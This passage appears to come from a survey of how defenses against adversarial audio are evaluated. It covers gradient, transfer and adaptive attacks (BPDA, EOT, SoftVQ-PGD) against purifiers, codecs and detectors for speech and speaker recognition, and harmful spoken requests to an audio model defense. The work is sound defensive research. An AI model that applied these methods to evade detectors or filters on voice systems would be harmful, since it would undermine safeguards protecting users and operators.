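Tests of the adversarial separation network, which tries to separate the attacker's change from the speech, used four attacks. Three of them (the fast gradient sign method, the momentum attack and projected gradient descent) follow the sign of the model's gradients and limit the largest change at any point. The fourth, decoupled direction and norm, also uses gradients but measures the size of the whole change, so it probably adds more evidence than another variant of the first three would.

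Jati and colleagues showed how much the measure of size can matter. They trained their speaker identification network on examples from either the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent, with a budget of 0.002, and then attacked it in four ways. The entries are accuracies:

| Test | No defense | Trained on fast gradient sign method | Trained on projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
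| Ordinary speech | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 25% | 20% | 73% |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 2% | 9% | 58% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner, overall change | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Training on projected gradient descent helped considerably against the three attacks that limit the l∞ distance, the largest change at any point of the waveform. It did little against the attack that minimizes the l2 distance, the overall change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

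The two measures allow different changes to the audio. In one second of audio with 16,000 points, changing every point by 0.002 gives an overall distance of 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.25. Changing a single point by 0.25 gives the same overall distance, but that is about 126 times the largest change a defense trained under the first measure would have seen. Jati and colleagues think this mismatch probably explains the failure. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because their l2 attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size.

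Two different attacks are called "Carlini–Wagner", so a list that gives only the name would be ambiguous. The retrained network had 58% accuracy against one and 9% against the other. The middle column shows that training on the fast gradient sign method, surprisingly, made the network slightly worse against that same attack.

Recent tests cover more attacks. Lin and colleagues built SARSteer from 100 pairs of requests in one collection. It cut attack success by 79% on unused requests from the same collection, by 63% on a set that includes deliberately distorted audio, and by 51% on a broader set of harmful requests. On a fourth set it cut success by 80%, but only 2.88% of those requests had worked without the defense.

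In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested a form of adversarial training for speech recognition against eight attacks. In training they used a ten-step version of projected gradient descent with momentum. The tests included a 1,000-step version, a Carlini–Wagner attack and several methods designed to carry over between models. With the defense, a Polish version of Whisper had a word error rate between 22.5% and 26.0% under all eight attacks. They ran only one of these attacks on the ordinary fine-tuned model, which had no defense, and its word error rate was 86.7%.

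### How the choice of attacks shapes the list

The eight attacks in Nafez and colleagues' comparison gave similar results, which could mean either that the defense is equally good against eight different threats or that the attacks are much alike. Nearly all of them use gradients, and all search for a small addition to the waveform on the same undefended model. The similar results are therefore good evidence that the researchers hadn't picked an unusually weak attack of this kind, but much weaker evidence of how the defense would perform against other kinds.

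Near-duplicate attacks are common in earlier work too. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, name both the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent in their summary of results. Lan and colleagues credit adversarial regularization with resisting the fast gradient sign method and "local distributional smoothness". Jati and colleagues describe local distributional smoothness as a technique within the defense, and write that the defense's designers ran only the fast gradient sign method as an attack. If Jati and colleagues are right, only one of the two items Lan and colleagues list is an attack.

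Other defenses have been credited based on tests against a single, convenient attack. According to Joshi and colleagues' review, Yuan and colleagues tested added noise and a lower sampling rate only against CommanderSong, their own attack, which hides commands in music. Andronic and colleagues tested MP3 compression only against the fast gradient sign method.

Nearly all of these experiments omit signal-processing attacks. Abdullah and colleagues point out that feature extraction usually follows fixed rules written by experts, so these attacks depend less on the particular model and can work with little access to it. That may make them attractive to outsiders, who are the main threat to a deployed system. Teams may omit these attacks partly because they need separate tools, whereas a team that already has gradient code can add another gradient attack in an afternoon.

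Weak settings can also make a strong attack easy to resist. Żelasko and colleagues call their projected gradient descent attack "weak" because it took only seven steps. At a budget of 0.01, it raised undefended Espresso's word error rate to 22.6%, while the one-step fast gradient sign method raised it to 65.3%. An iterative attack should normally do more damage than a single step. When they retrained Espresso without label smoothing, a routine technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident, the order reversed, with projected gradient descent reaching 58.6% and the one-step attack 22.2%.

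On the original model, the one-step attack caused nearly three times as many errors as the seven-step attack with changes of the same size. A team that had run only the seven-step attack might have wrongly concluded that small changes barely affected the model.

Jati and colleagues checked their attack settings by increasing the number of steps. The retrained network's accuracy was about 48% after 10 steps of projected gradient descent, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100. Accuracy had nearly levelled off, so more steps would probably have changed little. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, under the other distance measure, cut accuracy to 9%, a weakness that adding steps to projected gradient descent would not have revealed.

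### Attacks carried over from another model

Some defenses claim to resist only transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on a different model from the one being attacked. This claim makes sense when the defended model is private. Many organizations fine-tune a public speech recognition model on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can't inspect the fine-tuned model but can download the public one.

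Nafez and colleagues found that keeping a fine-tuned model secret gives little protection when the model it was built from is public. Averaged over three languages and four models, ordinary fine-tuned systems had a word error rate of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attacks computed on the public model. The added sound was at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech. In a separate experiment, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

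TransferBreaker trains the private model on attacks computed on the public model, mixed with attacks that use gradients from both. It also penalizes the private model when an attack moves its internal representation away from the public model's representation of clean speech. The average error rate under transfer attacks was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. The defense raised the error rate on clean speech by 2.5 points, to 18.9%.

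Nafez and colleagues also gave the attacker more access. The figures below are word error rates for the Polish version of Whisper. The simpler defense trains only on attacks from the public model.

| Where the attacker computes the change | Simpler defense | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Public model | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Attacker's own copy, trained with the same defense | 57.6% | 44.1% |
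| The private model itself | 65.8% | 57.5% |

With TransferBreaker, switching among the eight attacks changed the error rate by 3.5 points, while changing what the attacker had access to raised it by 33 points. The three attacked rows of the table are therefore more informative about this defense than a list of eight attack names would be. The simpler defense even looks slightly better in tests that use only the public model, because it was trained for that case.

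Nafez and colleagues' main claim is that their defense reduces attacks carried over from the public model, and the 27.8% figure supports this narrow claim. A survey that shortened it to "resists projected gradient descent" would omit that the figure depends on the attacks being carried over from that model.

Researchers have disagreed about whether attacks transfer between speech recognition systems. Abdullah and colleagues reported that gradient-based attacks "almost universally fail to transfer". They found success extremely unlikely even between two copies of one system trained separately with the same data, settings and initial random seeds. Chen and colleagues replied that transfer is entirely feasible under similar conditions, including from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft system. They attributed earlier failures to altered recordings in which the features of the target phrase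 were too weak, rather than to anything inherent in speech recognition, and released their working examples.

Working examples are enough to refute a claim that transfer is impossible, but they don't establish how often it works. "Almost universally" leaves room for exceptions, so both reports may be accurate. Part of the disagreement also disappears once the attacker's goal is clear. Chen and colleagues' explanation concerns attacks that aim for a chosen phrase, while Nafez and colleagues count any transcription error. When Żelasko and colleagues moved their hidden-phrase attack from Espresso to DeepSpeech 2, the system's error rate on the speaker's words was 81.2%, but the error against the attacker's phrase was 99.5%. The attack ruined the transcript without producing the command. (They think the unusually large changes computed on Espresso may explain the damage.)

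Transfer also depends on how the models are related. Nafez and colleagues' private models began as copies of the public one, whereas Abdullah and colleagues trained each copy separately, so the Nafez results don't overturn the earlier finding about unrelated systems. In speaker recognition, where the attacker often only needs the system to name the wrong person, Jati and colleagues found strong transfer between different designs. Changes computed on a large network cut a smaller one's accuracy from 98% to 8%, and changes computed on the smaller network cut the large one's accuracy from 87% to 36%.

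Attacks seem to transfer reliably between a model and its fine-tuned versions when any error will do, but much less reliably to an unrelated system when the attacker wants a specific phrase. Tests with transferred attacks therefore need a baseline that shows how well the attack works without the defense. When Żelasko and colleagues generated attacks on DeepSpeech 2 with the fast gradient sign method, at a perturbation budget of 0.001, and tested them on undefended Espresso, the error rate rose only from 4.4% to 5.4%, so almost any defense could have appeared to resist them.

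### How much 100 recordings can establish

Attacks on speech systems can take a lot of computing time, so researchers often test on small samples. Żelasko and colleagues used 100 recordings, and Lin and colleagues used 50 for some of their tests. Even if no attack succeeds in such a sample, the true success rate may be above zero.

Suppose an attack succeeds against a defense with probability p on each recording. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 100 trials:

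(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A defense that stops all 100 attack recordings in a test could still let through up to about 3% of such attacks. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it is 6% for 50 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. A 3% rate may be harmless in a dictation program but not at a bank. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 different recordings has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

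Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on natural speech, but the attacks rarely succeeded even without it, so these small samples show little about whether the defense works. Harmful requests in a celebrity's accent succeeded 0 times out of 50 both with and without SARSteer. For requests spoken with a laugh, the number of successes fell from 2 without the defense to 0 with it. If the defense had no effect and each success was equally likely to occur with or without it, both would occur without it one time in four.

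The calculation also holds only if the recordings are a random sample of the audio that matters. Żelasko and colleagues took the first 100 recordings from a standard test set of read English. If the files are grouped by speaker, those 100 could come from very few voices, and the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. The 3% limit also doesn't extend to a different attack, a larger budget or another kind of audio. For example, even if the fast gradient sign method fails on 100 clean audiobook recordings, projected gradient descent could still succeed often on phone calls.

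## Tests by an attacker who knows the defense

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense, has to include every part of the defended system in the search for a harmful change. Suppose a purifier g cleans each recording before a speech recognition model f transcribes it. Let x be the recording, δ the attacker's change, y the words actually spoken, and L the loss, a number that rises as the transcript gets worse. A non-adaptive attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximizes

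L(f(x + δ), y)

and meets the purifier only when the evaluator switches it on. An adaptive attacker maximizes

L(f(g(x + δ)), y)

In the non-adaptive search, a change that the purifier would erase can score as well as one it would let through, whereas in the adaptive search a change scores well only if it still does harm after purification.

A detector adds another condition, because the attacker has to fool the model without setting off the alarm. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, describe a detector that transcribes every recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation g, such as lowering and restoring the sampling rate. If the two transcripts differ too much, it flags the recording as an attack. An attacker who wants the phrase τ therefore needs both transcripts to come out as τ. Within a limit on the largest change at any point, the adaptive attack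 minimizes

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the target phrase. Hussain and colleagues also ran the attack without the second term. Even when they amplified the changes until they peaked only about 5 decibels below the speech, the two best versions of the detector classified at least 97% of recordings correctly. Extra volume did not help an attacker who ignored the defense.

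### Blocked and random gradients

Most adaptive attacks follow gradients, so they can fail even when harmful changes to the input exist. For example, suppose a purifier rounds every point of the waveform to a coarse scale. A small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack then fails, even though the system may be as vulnerable as before.

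Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways a defense can obscure the gradients an attacker uses. Rounding and similar operations "shatter" the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Randomness in the defense makes the gradient different on every run. Passing the input through a network many times can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a 2018 machine learning conference, all claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on one of these effects. Attacks built to get around the effects defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits of the original threat models.

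Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Run the recording through the real purifier and the model, and compute the loss.
2. Compute how the loss would change if the purified audio changed.
3. Carry that gradient back to the original recording as if the purifier had left the audio untouched.
4. Adjust the recording accordingly and repeat.

A purifier is meant to leave ordinary speech nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the shortcut in the third step amounts to

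∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), with the right-hand side evaluated at the point g(x)

If the purifier changes the audio too much for this to work, the attacker can instead pass the gradient back through a smooth approximation of it. The forward pass must still use the real purifier. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

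For random defenses they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other co-authors had introduced in 2017. If the defense draws a transformation t at random from a set T, a change that beats one draw may fail against the next, so the attacker optimizes the average result over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from K sampled draws:

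∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇ f(tₖ(x))

The attacker needs to know how the defense draws its randomness, but not which draw will come up.

Diffusion purifiers can run a network many times on each recording, which can make gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by searching only among inputs that the purifier would leave unchanged, so the gradient does not have to pass through the purifier.

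### Signs of a failed attack

When an adaptive attack does little damage, either the defense is strong or the search went wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to a failed search:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Some inputs survive even when the attack has no size limit.
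- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget brings no more success.

A well-run attack should not produce any of these five results, because an attacker should never do worse with more steps, more information or more freedom.

Żelasko and colleagues' undefended Espresso model showed the first of these signs, probably because label smoothing, a routine training choice, had unintentionally made its gradients less useful to an attacker.

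Hussain and colleagues tested linear predictive coding, one of WaveGuard's transformations, which reduces speech to the settings of a simulated vocal tract and rebuilds the sound from them. They first attacked it with the simple form of BPDA, which treats the transformation as if it left the audio unchanged. The detector caught every attack, even when they raised the limit on the change from 2,000 to 16,000, on a scale that ends at 32,768, and the added noise peaked about 2 decibels above the speech. They then wrote a version of the transformation that gradients could pass through, and the new attack defeated the detector with changes averaging 2,167. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have listed BPDA as an attack that WaveGuard resists.

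The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test of whether a defense merely hides its gradients, and argue that the signs don't cover every case and cannot settle the question.

### Three attacks on neural audio codecs

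Prescott and colleagues found a case in speech recognition where an adaptive attack failed less visibly. They used neural audio codecs, networks that compress and rebuild speech, as purifiers. The codec's encoder turns the waveform into a row of numbers, r₁. A codebook, which is a learned list of such rows, supplies the closest entry, Q₁(r₁). The next codebook encodes whatever that entry missed, and so on:

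r₂ = r₁ − Q₁(r₁), r₃ = r₂ − Q₂(r₂), …

The decoder rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. A codec with few codebooks discards a lot of detail, which may include the attacker's change but also parts of the speech. Using more codebooks preserves more of both. Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32 in three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, and passed audio through them before it reached the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

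They ran three attacks on English read speech, all aiming for any transcription error. Each took 100 steps and limited the largest change at any point. The attacks differed only in how they computed the gradient:

- **Projected gradient descent** used the gradient of the speech recognition model alone and ignored the codec. They ran it on 1,000 utterances.
- **BPDA with EOT** ran the real codec but carried the gradient back as if the codec had changed nothing. The codec itself is not random, so the averaging was over eight copies of the recording with slight noise added, to smooth out the jumps between codebook entries. Because of the computing cost, they used 500 of the 1,000 utterances.
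- **SoftVQ-PGD** replaced the jumps with a smooth blend of codebook entries during the search and brought back the real codec for the final test. It used the same 500 utterances.

The codecs did well against the non-adaptive attack at a budget of 0.001. Mimi cut Whisper's word error rate from 38.46% to 8.94% and wav2vec 2.0's from 10.06% to 5.17%. A medium number of codebooks often gave the fewest errors, which suggested that designers should choose one.

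The table gives Whisper's word error rates under the non-adaptive attack and under BPDA with EOT. The codecs run at about the same bitrate as Opus, a conventional compression format.

| Defense | Non-adaptive, budget 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 104.69% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 32.57% | 55.08% |
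| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53% | 7.10% | 11.15% | 24.66% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07% | 7.03% | 8.70% | 16.09% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94% | 7.04% | 10.77% | 23.15% |

With no defense, projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.005 raised Whisper's error rate from 5.25% on clean speech to 76.78%. With the neural codecs, the error rate at the same budget was about 7%. Taken alone, this looks like strong resistance to an attacker who knows everything about the defense.

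The adaptive result looks suspicious next to the non-adaptive ones. An attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the budget caused fewer errors than one who ignored the codec. For all three codecs, the gap is too large for the smaller sample to explain. An adaptive attacker can always use the non-adaptive attack, so the true adaptive error rate at a budget of 0.005 cannot be lower than the non-adaptive rate at 0.001.

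Prescott and colleagues found the cause by tracking the loss that each attack was trying to increase. BPDA with EOT raised it only modestly, even at large budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised it much more. Other checks could easily have missed the problem. Errors rose with the budget, as they should. In small trials on 50 recordings, changing the number of steps, the number of copies or the amount of noise did not alter the overall pattern. Doubling the steps, as Carlini and colleagues advise, would therefore probably not have revealed the problem, since extra steps help little if the gradient points the wrong way. BPDA with EOT was not weak in general either, since it pushed Whisper's error rate with MP3 to 59.15%.

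SoftVQ-PGD gives the attacker a better gradient by replacing the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries. For an input r, entry eⱼ gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ)

where τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the weights are spread. Take a codebook with just two entries, 0 and 1, and an input of 0.4. The real codec outputs 0, and would still output 0 if the input moved to 0.41, so the gradient is zero. With τ = 1, the weights are 55% and 45%, the output is 0.45, and it shifts whenever the input does. With τ = 0.1, the weights are 88% and 12%, which is much closer to the real codec. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ from about 1 to 0.1 during the search, so the attacker began with a smooth problem and ended with one close to the real codec.

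At a budget of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD caused substantially more errors than either of the other attacks at low and medium numbers of codebooks, and the apparent advantage of medium settings largely disappeared. Errors often fell or leveled off as the number of codebooks grew, except for DAC with Whisper. A designer relying on the non-adaptive test would have chosen a setting whose advantage depended on the attacker not knowing the defense. Prescott and colleagues don't present the new figures as the worst case, because they used one temperature schedule for every codec and a tuned schedule might cause more errors.

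A survey that records only whether a defense faced an adaptive test would treat BPDA with EOT and SoftVQ-PGD alike, although the first is a standard tool with a poor gradient and the second is built around the defense's inner workings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defenses that had already been tested with adaptive attacks, including a detector for speech recognition. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. The evaluator has to work out what a particular defense depends on and design the attack to target it.

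### Resistance as a higher cost

Few defenses stop a well-designed adaptive attack at every budget, so researchers often claim only that the defense makes attacks harder. In speech, this usually means the attacker must add louder noise, which is easier to hear.

Hussain and colleagues measured how much distortion an attacker who knows the defense must add to a recording to break each of five transformations in WaveGuard. They used 100 recordings and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They scored the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They counted a transformation as broken once the score fell to 0.5 or below.

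| Transformation | AUROC, non-adaptive | AUROC, adaptive | Average size of the change | Peak level relative to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Rebuilding from a spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

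The non-adaptive test, which used Carlini and Wagner's attack, did not distinguish between the five transformations. Under the adaptive attack, filtering barely increased the change an attacker had to make to the audio, while rebuilding the sound from a spectrogram forced a change 30 times as large as an undefended model required. When changes were limited to 500, which is already fairly audible, no attack got the target phrase into both transcripts if the detector used linear predictive coding or the spectrogram. Hussain and colleagues call these two transformations robust because the attacker needs clearly audible noise to get past them.

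A measured cost has the same weakness as a measured success rate. Let C(D, A) be the size of the change that attack A needs to beat defense D, and C\*(D) the smallest change that would be enough for any attack. Then

C\*(D) ≤ min { C(D, A₁), …, C(D, Aₙ) }

The experiments can put an upper limit on how much an attacker must change the audio to defeat a defense, but the defender wants to know the lower limit. Linear predictive coding seemed to withstand changes of 16,000 until Hussain and colleagues improved the attack's gradient. A change of 2,167 was then enough, and a better attack might need even less.

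In *Dompteur*, also from 2021, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues accept that adversarial examples will exist and try to make attacks harder by forcing the changes to be audible. Their system removes sounds that people cannot hear and frequencies that speech does not need, and it trains the speech recognition model on what is left. This gives an attacker less room to hide an inaudible change. They tested the system against an adaptive attacker who took the filtering into account, and used a listening test to confirm that people could clearly hear the resulting changes.

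Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, make a similar argument for a defense that needs almost no extra computation. Computers can store the numbers in a neural network with more or fewer digits, and an attack tuned at one precision often fails at another. The simplest version of the defense picks one of three precisions at random for each recording. In one test on Whisper, attacks computed at 32-bit precision always produced the target phrase at that precision but failed 72% and 61% of the time at two 16-bit precisions. With random switching they failed 43.8% of the time, so more than half still succeeded without being adapted to the defense, partly because the defense picks the attacker's precision one time in three.

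A second version transcribes each recording at all three precisions and raises an alarm if the transcripts disagree. Pizarro and colleagues also combined it with DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures how uncertain the model is about each piece of text it outputs. Their adaptive attack looks for one change that produces the target phrase τ at every precision p in the set P:

minimize ‖δ‖ + c · (1/|P|) · Σₚ ℓₚ(x + δ, τ)

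This is EOT with only three possible draws, so the attacker can compute the average exactly. The results below cover 100 attacks on each of three German speech recognition models. The last column compares the energy of the speech with that of the added noise, so a lower number means louder noise.

| Detector | AUROC, non-adaptive | AUROC, adaptive | Speech-to-noise ratio, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
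| Precision switching | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Combination of the two scores | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| DistriBlock's measure at all three precisions | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

Every adaptive attack produced exactly the phrase the attacker wanted. Precision switching alone detected these attacks no better than guessing. The non-adaptive attacks on the same models had signal-to-noise ratios of 19.0 to 20.0 decibels, and evading the detector required only 1.0 to 2.4 decibels more noise. Applying DistriBlock's measure at all three precisions did not improve detection, but it made the attack far noisier, and on one model the noise had slightly more energy than the speech.

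Such loud noise is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to stay unnoticed. However, Pizarro and colleagues gave the adaptive search 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the non-adaptive attacks, and a longer search might have found quieter changes. They also judged audibility by the ratio, without testing listeners, although few people would miss noise as loud as the speech. The larger uncertainty is whether anyone will be listening, because audible noise protects a person who is holding the phone but does little for a smart speaker in an empty house or a bank's automated phone line.

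Adaptive attackers weaken most defenses, but by very different amounts. Pizarro and colleagues nevertheless write, without citing a source, that weakness to adaptive attacks is "shared equally by all existing defense frameworks". If they mean that an attacker who can add unlimited noise will always win, the remark is true but uninformative, since such an attacker can drown out the speaker. In Pizarro and colleagues' own results, DistriBlock kept an AUROC of about 0.69 against noisier attacks, while precision switching fell to 0.48. WaveGuard's best transformation required the attacker to make a change 27 times as large as its worst did. Athalye and colleagues found that one of the nine image defenses, a form of adversarial training, performed as claimed under their attacks.

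### When authors attack their own defenses

Hussain et al. and Pizarro et al. each designed the attacks on their own defenses. Two more studies from 2026 show how much the results depend on how authors design such attacks.

Bai and colleagues tested purifiers for speaker verification, including their own purifiers, which learn what noise to add. Their adaptive attacker computes gradients through the purifier and the verification model together. The table gives equal error rates after 50 steps of an iterative attack with momentum.

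| Purifier | Attacker ignores the purifier | Attacker includes the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure, a diffusion purifier | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, plain addition | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, one diffusion-style step | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two diffusion-style steps | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Random noise had the lowest error rate in the non-adaptive test and one of the highest in the adaptive test. Bai and colleagues also reported that one of their own designs did worst of all.

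The low adaptive figures are harder to interpret. AudioPure and random noise performed almost identically when the attacker ignored them, and Bai and colleagues attribute most of AudioPure's protection to the noise it adds. Yet the adaptive attack produced four times as high an error rate against random noise as against AudioPure. AudioPure also has a denoising network, which may make harmful changes rarer or may only make the gradient harder to follow. Averaging over several random draws could help distinguish these explanations, but Bai and colleagues don't report doing this. Fifty steps may also be too few, since going from 50 to 200 raised the error rate from 69.35% to 81.20% even without a purifier. The 9.35% figure is therefore a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker can do, and the true maximum could be considerably higher.

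Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, trained a synthetic speech detector on recordings with adversarial changes between 4 and 8 kilohertz, where speech synthesizers tend to leave traces. Their adaptive attacker knows this and changes only frequencies below 4 kilohertz. Under this attack, the equal error rate was 7.93% for their detector and 22.10% for a baseline without the defense, compared with 0.53% and 1.19% on unaltered recordings.

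Confining an attack to the band that the training left out limits the attacker, even though it seems tailored to the defense, because a search over the whole spectrum could find the same changes and others. Cui and colleagues also gave this attack a budget of 0.005, compared with 0.002 for their ordinary projected gradient descent, under which the two systems had error rates of 3.81% and 11.42%. Both rates roughly doubled under the band-limited attack. The baseline had no special training for the attacker to sidestep, so the larger budget probably explains most of the increase. Cui and colleagues say the result proves that their detector does not merely rely on masked gradients, but one attack that did limited damage cannot prove that. A full-spectrum attack at 0.005 would have been a better test.

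The main argument for letting authors attack their own defenses is that they know them best. They have the code and the trained model, and they know which parts worried them during development. Hussain and colleagues used this knowledge when they noticed that BPDA was failing against linear predictive coding. They wrote a stronger attack on their own defense, whereas an outsider in a hurry might have taken BPDA's failure as evidence that the defense worked.

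Knowing a defense well doesn't make someone good at breaking it, and authors have reasons to stop trying early. A paper is easier to publish if the defense survives. A failed attack also confirms what they already believe, so they are less likely to check it for bugs. The best evidence of how this can turn out comes from nine image defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined. All nine were claimed to be highly robust to adaptive, white-box attacks, and seven were less robust than claimed.

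Readers can accept a successful attack with little trust in the authors, since anyone with the altered recordings can play them to the system and check the output. This makes Pizarro and colleagues' finding that precision switching fails against an informed attacker convincing, and they had every incentive to find the opposite. When authors report that their own attack failed, readers have to judge how hard they tried. Authors can help by showing how far the attack moved the loss, trying more than one way of computing the gradient, and reporting the non-adaptive result at the same budget as a minimum. They can also release the attack code so that someone with less at stake can continue the work.

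## Re-tests by other researchers

Researchers who re-test someone else's defense lose nothing if it fails, and they can publish the failure. They can use attacks invented after the defense appeared, and they can compare many defenses on one model with the same recordings and budget. But a team that spends a month attacking a defense without breaking it has little to write up, so published re-tests probably include a higher share of failed defenses than a random sample would.

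### One setup for 22 transformations

By 2022, researchers had tried five ways of transforming audio to protect speaker recognition, but had tested them against only a few non-adaptive attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested all five and 17 more in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, and released their code as a platform called SpeakerGuard. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who surveyed speech recognition.) Seven of the 22 transformations alter the waveform, for example by rounding, smoothing or adding noise. Another seven are standard speech compressors, and the other eight are versions of the team's own method, feature compression, which groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average.

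The researchers used seven attacks. The four white-box attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and two Carlini–Wagner attacks. The three black-box attacks were FAKEBOB, SirenAttack and Kenansville, a signal-processing attack that needs only the system's decisions. Varying the settings produced 22 tests for each transformation.

The main model had to pick the speaker out of ten enrolled people, and it was right on 99.8% of 1,000 ordinary recordings. The attacker submitted files and succeeded if the model named anyone else. These are some of the accuracies when the attacker ignored the transformation:

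| Transformation | Ordinary speech | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, lowest confidence | Carlini–Wagner, highest confidence | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% | 40.6% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 67.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% | 31.7% |
| Average smoothing | 98.1% | 0% | 96.8% | 0% | 21.9% |
| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4% | 0% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 11.4% |
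| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 20.8% | 91.4% | 42.0% | 26.7% |

The confidence setting controls how far the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps going after it first causes an error. With average smoothing, accuracy was 96.8% at the lowest setting and zero at the highest, where the added noise was about 23 decibels louder.

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each transformation. They used BPDA against rounding and compression, and EOT against the random transformations. Most of the transformations became ineffective, including those from earlier papers. Random noise and feature compression failed against white-box attackers but still resisted black-box ones fairly well.

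Variable-bit-rate MP3 and AAC compression were easier to defeat than the constant-bit-rate versions when the attacker had access to the model, but harder when the attacker did not. Chen and colleagues think the varying bit rate makes the system's output jump in ways that distort the direction that some attacks estimate from queries. They name other black-box attacks that might work better, so the advantage may not last.

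### Compression that BPDA did not break

BPDA cut accuracy by 70.1 percentage points against variable-bit-rate AAC and 59.8 against variable-bit-rate MP3, while the added noise grew by at most 4.1 decibels. Against the five constant-bit-rate compressors, it did no better than attacks that ignored the compression when changes to the audio were limited to a budget of 0.002. Chen and colleagues report this as a failure to evade the compressors, which a reader could easily take as evidence that the compressors are robust.

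Projected gradient descent greatly reduced accuracy even when it took no account of the compression. Accuracy fell to 0.1% or less with constant-bit-rate MP3, to below 3% with AAC, and to between 14% and 23%, depending on the number of steps, with Opus, the best of the five. An attacker who knows about the compression can still use these attacks, so BPDA's failure isn't evidence that the compressors work. FAKEBOB, which doesn't need gradients from the model, was more effective when it took the compression into account, and cut accuracy with constant-bit-rate AAC from 76.4% to 23.1%.

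The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on noise, got past constant-bit-rate compression with BPDA, but it needed noise about 18 decibels louder for MP3 and 20 decibels louder for AAC. A poor gradient may explain some of this increase. BPDA relies on a transformation leaving audio almost unchanged, and Chen and colleagues found this much less true of constant-bit-rate compression than of rounding or variable-bit-rate compression. The compressed speech also drifts out of time with the original. They concluded that the attack needed a better approximation and left that to future work.

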